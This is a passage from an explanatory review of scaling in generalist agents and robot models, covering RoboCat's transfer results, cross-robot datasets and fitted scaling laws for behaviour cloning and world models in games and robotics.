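RoboCat's experience carried over to some new tasks much better than to others. The researchers fine-tuned it to lift a gear with a robot arm it had not trained on, which had a three-fingered hand and twice as many controls as any it had used. Before fine-tuning, their restricted version had failed completely on this robot. The full RoboCat succeeded 56% of the time after 500 demonstrations and 86% after 1,000. But it succeeded only 13% of the time at fitting wooden shapes into matching holes with a familiar arm, even after 1,000 demonstrations.

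Bousmalis and colleagues also found some evidence that larger networks get more out of shared training. They compared two sizes of RoboCat, each trained on hundreds of tasks, with vision models fine-tuned on a single simulated task each. The smaller RoboCat, with 364 million parameters, was about as good as the full-size one at stacking but much worse at harder building tasks. At building towers, it did worse than the single-task models, while the full-size version beat them.

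The full RoboCat outperformed models trained only to build towers, as defenders of scale predicted, although its other training tasks were also robot manipulation. The single-task models had only 197 million and 438 million parameters, so RoboCat may have done better just because it was larger. Comparing it with an equally large network trained only to build towers would separate the effect of size from the effect of training on many tasks.

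RoboCat weakens the distillation objection in another way. The researchers fine-tuned the network on 100 to 1,000 human demonstrations of a new task, then ran it on real robots to generate far more episodes on its own. They added these episodes to the training data and trained the next RoboCat on all of it. The fine-tuned generalist served as the expert for each new task, so nobody needed to train a specialist from scratch. The researchers completed one round of this successfully, which leaves open how long the improvement would continue.

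### Experience from other robots and from the web

The Gato paper noted that control has no equivalent of the web's supply of text. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) describes an attempt to build one by pooling data from 22 different robots at 21 institutions, covering 527 skills. A large model trained on this data, called RT-X, improved the capabilities of several of the robots by drawing on experience from the others. This is positive transfer between different robot bodies, which goes further than transfer from one stacking task to another. All the robots were still handling objects, so the result fits the pattern in which related experience helps, and it shows that related experience can include data from a different robot.

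Vision-language-action models also draw on data with no robots in it. A developer takes a large model already trained on images and text, usually at someone else's expense, and trains it on robot recordings to output actions. Gato, by contrast, learned text, images and control together, starting from random parameters. Developers hope the model can already recognize a banana or a drawer, so that it needs the scarce robot data only to learn how to move.

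A version of Gato pretrained on text and images, without control data, was a small test of the same idea. The pretraining helped in DM Lab, where the agent had to find coloured apples by sight. It made no difference or hurt performance on cartpole and assembly, where the agent received no images. This is roughly what we would expect if the benefit comes from recognizing objects.

RoboCat's experiments suggest that visual pretraining is a poor substitute for training on robot tasks. Bousmalis and colleagues tried 59 pretrained vision models and chose the best two, both of which had been trained to match pictures with captions. These two did very poorly on a new real-world task after fine-tuning on up to 1,000 demonstrations, while RoboCat did well with 500. A vision-language-action model can benefit from both kinds of training, because it learns from web data and then trains on recordings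 of many robot tasks.

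## Whether larger agents follow power laws as language models do

As agents get larger, their loss often follows a power law, as it does in language models. Since Gato, several groups have fitted the scaling curves that Reed and colleagues did not, for agents that imitate players and for models of games and robots. But the exponents vary widely between setups, and a lower loss has not always produced a better agent.

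### Imitating one expert at a time

In *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (2023), Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues fitted scaling laws to behaviour cloning, the method DeepMind had used a year earlier for Gato's control tasks. They trained separate agents for eight Atari games, with 1,000 to 5 million parameters, and for the dungeon game NetHack, with 200,000 to 200 million. The NetHack agents learned to imitate AutoAscend, a program that plays by hand-written rules.

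The researchers trained networks of different sizes with the same compute budget and noted which did best. A network that is too small cannot reproduce the expert's behavior, and one that is too large uses up the budget before it has seen enough data. They repeated this for budgets up to 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and fitted a curve to the best sizes.

In NetHack, the network size with the lowest loss grew as compute to the power 0.61 (95% interval 0.52 to 0.71). The researchers also ran every network in the game, and the size with the highest return grew as compute to the power 0.51. A second fitting method gave about 0.6 for both exponents.

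Return correlated closely with loss in every game. Reed and colleagues had found no reliable link between the two, but they studied tasks left out of training, whereas Tuyls and colleagues measured loss on new episodes of the same game played by the same expert. Tuyls and colleagues also chose games that award points often, and they caution that scores may not rise smoothly where rewards are rare.

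The fitted laws passed a test that was not possible with Gato's three data points. For 40 billion samples of NetHack play, they predicted that loss would be lowest with 138 million parameters and return highest with 32 million. The larger network's loss was almost exactly as predicted, and the smaller network's return was slightly higher than predicted. The fourfold difference in size shows that loss can be a poor guide to how large an agent should be, even where it predicts return well.

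In NetHack, the best agent scored 7,784 with one type of character, well above the 4,504 of the best earlier agent trained only on recordings, but the expert, AutoAscend, averaged 17,274. Tuyls and colleagues found that the return curve would flatten well below the expert's average. One possible cause is that the agents lacked information about earlier play. AutoAscend keeps track of much of the game's history, and the agents' loss kept falling as the researchers lengthened the context to 4,096. Gato's much shorter context window may have similarly held it back.

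On Atari, the agents trained by Tuyls and colleagues matched their experts in seven of the eight games with at most 5 million parameters. Gato, with 1.18 billion, averaged 31% of expert performance on its main Atari set. Tuyls and colleagues had about a billion samples for each game. Gato had 1.26 billion tokens for all 51 games, about 25 million per game, and one screen takes many tokens. A shortage of fresh recordings, as well as a lack of capacity, may therefore have limited Gato's scores.

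### How image encoding changes the best model size

In *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024) asked how a developer should split extra compute between a larger network and more data. Their main dataset was 8.6 years of human play in *Bleeding Edge*, a four-against-four combat game. They trained some networks to imitate the players and others as world models, which predict what the environment will do after a given action. A world model needs a planner or a separate policy to choose the actions.

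For both tasks, the researchers fitted the best size N to the compute C as

N ∝ C^a

If the best model size grows as compute to the power a, ten times more compute multiplies that size by 10^a. Training compute is roughly proportional to size times data, so the data grows by a factor of about 10/10^a. If 100 million parameters is the best size for an agent's current budget and a = 0.32, ten times the compute calls for about 210 million parameters (10^0.32 ≈ 2.1) and about 4.8 times the data. With a = 0.5, the usual value for language models, it calls for about 316 million parameters and about 3.2 times the data.

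| Task and image encoding | Exponent a | Growth in size | Growth in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model (Hoffmann and colleagues) | 0.50 | 3.2× | 3.2× |
| World model, 256 tokens per image | 0.49 | 3.1× | 3.2× |
| World model, 540 tokens per image | 0.62 | 4.2× | 2.4× |
| Behaviour cloning, 540 tokens per image | 0.32 | 2.1× | 4.8× |
| Behaviour cloning, one vector per image | 0.66 | 4.6× | 2.2× |

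The encoding changes how much computation goes into each action. The transformer processes 556 inputs per action when each timestep has 540 image tokens and 16 action tokens, but only one when each image is encoded as a single vector. A small network that takes tokens therefore uses hundreds of times more computation per action than one of the same size that takes vectors, and it can keep improving on new data for much longer.

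The tokenized cloning network also learns from few of its tokens, because only the 16 action tokens count towards its loss. Pearce and colleagues reproduced this effect with tiny language models trained on Shakespeare. When they counted only one character in 16 towards the loss and grouped the possible answers into two broad classes, the exponent fell from 0.63 to 0.15.

The difference between the two cloning results is less certain than the table suggests. The researchers could not use their preferred fitting method for tokenized cloning, because most of those networks were still improving when training ended. The fallback method gave an exponent of 0.32 for tokenized cloning and 0.47 for cloning with one vector per image, so the gap is much smaller when both are fitted the same way. The researchers also report that the best size for tokenized cloning rose from 2 million parameters at 10¹⁸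 FLOP to 11 million at 10¹⁹, a 5.5-fold increase, whereas an exponent of 0.32 implies about a twofold increase.

Gato is closer to the tokenized design, since it reads each image as many patches. If the low exponent carries over, DeepMind should have spent most of any extra compute on more data. But Pearce and colleagues never trained on the same data twice, whereas DeepMind repeated Gato's smaller datasets.

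For world models, they tested the law by training a model of 894 million parameters with about ten times more compute than any run in the fit. The best model size and amount of data were close to the prediction. They did not run this test for cloning. They fitted loss rather than return throughout, and to justify this, they reanalysed the results of Tuyls and colleagues and found correlations between loss and return stronger than −0.94 in every game. They suspect that earlier reports of a weak link came from repeated training on small datasets.

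### One game or many

Until 2026, these studies had mostly trained each network on a single game, whereas Gato's promise depended on sharing one network across many. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (Kim, 2026) compared the two approaches using world models for 26 Atari games, each with a fixed set of 100,000 recorded steps, about two hours of play.

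Kim first trained a separate world model for each game, at sizes from about 6 million to 300 million parameters. Larger models predicted better in 12 games, while in six others, increasing the size beyond a small model made no difference. In another six, including Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, the largest models did worse than medium-sized ones. In Pong and Q*bert, performance got worse as models grew, then recovered at larger sizes.

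Kim explains these patterns with the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can fit its training data almost perfectly. Near the threshold, a model tends to learn chance details in the recordings. Well past it, the error can fall again. The threshold differs from game to game.

A single model trained on all 26 games scaled more predictably. Past the threshold, its performance improved or held steady on every game as it grew to about 1.2 billion parameters. Kim suggests that the variety of games keeps the model from overfitting to any one of them. This is encouraging for generalist agents because a developer can add parameters without checking which games' performance will drop.

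This is still a trend like Gato's, with only three configurations past the threshold and no fitted exponent. At equal size, single-game models also had lower loss than shared models in all four games Kim compared. Kim then trained policies inside the simulated games, and they reached a median expert-normalized score of 77%. Those policies used the single-game models, so it is unclear whether a larger shared model leads to better play.

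Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, trained actual policies on many games at once. They collected more than 8,300 hours of people playing over 40 mostly 3D games, and trained networks of 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters on five fractions of the data. For the largest, they fitted test loss against the number of frames D:

L(D) = 1.111 + (17/D)^0.2336

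Doubling the data removes about 15% of the loss above the floor of 1.111. The formula describes data, not model size, and rests on five dataset sizes with three fitted constants. Larger networks generally had lower loss, but their scores in two simple test games were uneven:

| Parameters | Layers | Seconds per hovercraft lap | Shooter: hits scored minus hits taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150M | 10 | 42 | 24 |
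| 300M | 20 | 37 | 21 |
| 600M | 9 | 44 | 28 |
| 1.2B | 22 | 37 | 37 |

The lap times follow the number of layers more closely than the number of parameters. Each figure averages only three runs, so this may be chance. But depth also helped in a toy driving problem that Yue and colleagues built. In it, a network can learn to brake whenever its brake light is on, because the light and braking usually occur together in the recordings, and then fail to brake for an obstacle. Deeper networks learned to respond to the obstacle sooner. In the full-scale experiments, larger networks relied more on what was on the screen and less on repeating their previous actions, except with the smallest dataset.

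Yue and colleagues judged the networks' play in commercial games without knowing which network was playing, and they preferred the largest one. They also compared two 600-million-parameter networks, one of which had first trained on about ten times more video, labelled with keystrokes that another network had predicted. That network had a much lower loss, but the judges did not significantly prefer its play. They suspect that it had learned movements from unrelated games. Loss may therefore predict performance less well when the training data is a broad mixture, as Gato's was, than when it comes from one expert playing one game.

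### More robot data and larger robot models

For robots, the evidence on training data is separate from the evidence on model size. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) varied only the amount of data used to train a vision-language-action model, from 3,000 to 20,000 hours of recordings. After fine-tuning, success on 25 real-world tasks rose throughout that range, with no sign of levelling off at 20,000 hours. The trends were similar on three types of robot. The finished model averaged only about 17% success on the full set of 100 tasks, so it still had much room to improve.

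Wu and colleagues call this a scaling law but give no formula. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) argue that the difference between a trend and a formula matters, because a trend "says nothing about how much it will improve" and developers cannot use it to decide whether to spend the next dollar on size or data.

RoboJEPA is a family of world models, with 22 million to 8 billion parameters, trained on recordings from 12 types of robot. Each model predicts how an image encoder will represent the next camera frame. To choose the robot's actions, a planner tries many sequences in the model and picks the one predicted to end closest to a picture of the goal.

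The researchers fitted four formulas to the models of up to 2 billion parameters and checked each against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. An ordinary power law in compute, with an exponent of −0.151 on real-robot recordings and −0.103 in simulation, missed by 0.0020 and 0.0037. A law whose exponent itself changes with compute,

L(C) = E + A · C^(α − γ ln C)

missed by only 0.0006 and 0.0014. Zholus and colleagues adopted it for that reason, which means the two largest models helped to choose the formula and no longer provide an independent test of it.

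The estimated floor E depends heavily on the formula. In simulation, it is 0.075 under the ordinary law and 0.171 under the second. If the second estimate is right, the models are already close to the lowest loss they can reach with the present data and training method. The researchers trained the models in several passes over a fixed collection of recordings, and they expect further progress to need more varied recordings as well as more parameters.

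Models that predicted better were also better at control. On a real robot arm, the 8-billion-parameter model grasped objects in 67% of attempts and lifted them in 50%, compared with 60% and 30% for the 4-billion-parameter version. Some abilities appeared only at high levels of training compute. In a simulated pushing task, no model succeeded until compute reached about 10²² FLOP, so a developer looking only at success rates in smaller runs would have seen no progress.

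The company Generalist AI saw a "phase transition" at 7 billion parameters, according to a blog summary of its announcement, *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025). Smaller models stopped absorbing new data, while larger ones kept improving. If this holds for other robot models, Gato was far too small to show the benefits of scale. The announcement also reports a law that predicts a fine-tuned model's next-action error from the amount of pretraining data. These are a company's claims about its own product, and they fit poorly with RoboJEPA's gradual improvement from much smaller sizes, though RoboJEPA is a world model and GEN-0 outputs actions.

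Developers can also scale the number of robot bodies. In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*, Ai and colleagues trained a separate walking expert for each of about 1,000 simulated bodies and distilled the experts into one policy, much as DeepMind had done for Gato. The more bodies they included, the better the policy controlled bodies it had not been trained on.

### Ways round the latency limit

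Gato had to stay small to control a real robot arm in real time. Later designs produce more actions from each run of the large network. The model of Wu and colleagues predicts 50 actions at once. At Gato's rate of 20 commands a second, that would cover 2.5 seconds of movement, leaving far more time to compute the next batch. But the later actions in each batch are based on an older view of the scene, so the robot may react late if something slips.

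Yue and colleagues kept one decision per frame but reduced the computation each decision needs. Their main transformer runs once per frame, and a much smaller network turns its output into eight keyboard and mouse tokens, which is about five times faster than producing every token with the main network. Their 1.2-billion-parameter model, almost exactly Gato's size, makes 40 decisions a second on a single consumer graphics card.

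RoboJEPA does not solve the problem because its planner takes several seconds per plan with the largest model, even on multiple processors. It therefore suits tasks that allow for this delay.

### Why agents may scale differently from text

Recorded actions are much scarcer than text. The 23 public datasets behind RoboJEPA contain 6,692 hours of robot recordings with matching actions, about a fortieth of the 270,000 hours that Generalist AI says it used for GEN-0. The company used half a million hours for the next model, GEN-1, which it acknowledges "does not solve all tasks". According to the news report *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*, the company collects much of this data by having people do manual work while wearing sensor-equipped pincers. Extra hours are therefore expensive, and if a scaling law shows that a model needs five times more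 data, developers may be able to afford it for text but not for robots.

Errors also build up over an episode. A cloning network's loss measures how well the network predicts the expert's next action in situations the expert reached. Once the agent is in control, a small mistake can take it somewhere the expert never went, where its next action is likely to be worse. Errors can also build up in a language model's output, but a robot that has dropped an object can't always pick it up again. Yue and colleagues had people take over when their agent got stuck, and added these corrections to the training data.

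RoboJEPA shows how this can hide the benefits of size. In a simulated task of reaching around an obstacle, a 300-million-parameter model at first beat a billion-parameter one. The researchers had trained the models to predict only two steps ahead from their own output, but the task needed longer plans. When they extended this to ten steps late in training and used sharper images, larger models again did better.

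Finally, agents' scores are often bounded, and an imitator's usually level off near its expert's. Tuyls and colleagues built this into their formula for the best return R at compute C:

R = 1 / (a · C^γ + b)

Here γ is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows and R approaches 1/b. In Atari, that limit was the expert's average score. In NetHack, even an agent that matched AutoAscend's score of about 17,000 would remain far below the human average of about 127,000. To exceed the expert's score, a developer would need better demonstrations or a method that can improve on the demonstrations, such as reinforcement learning.
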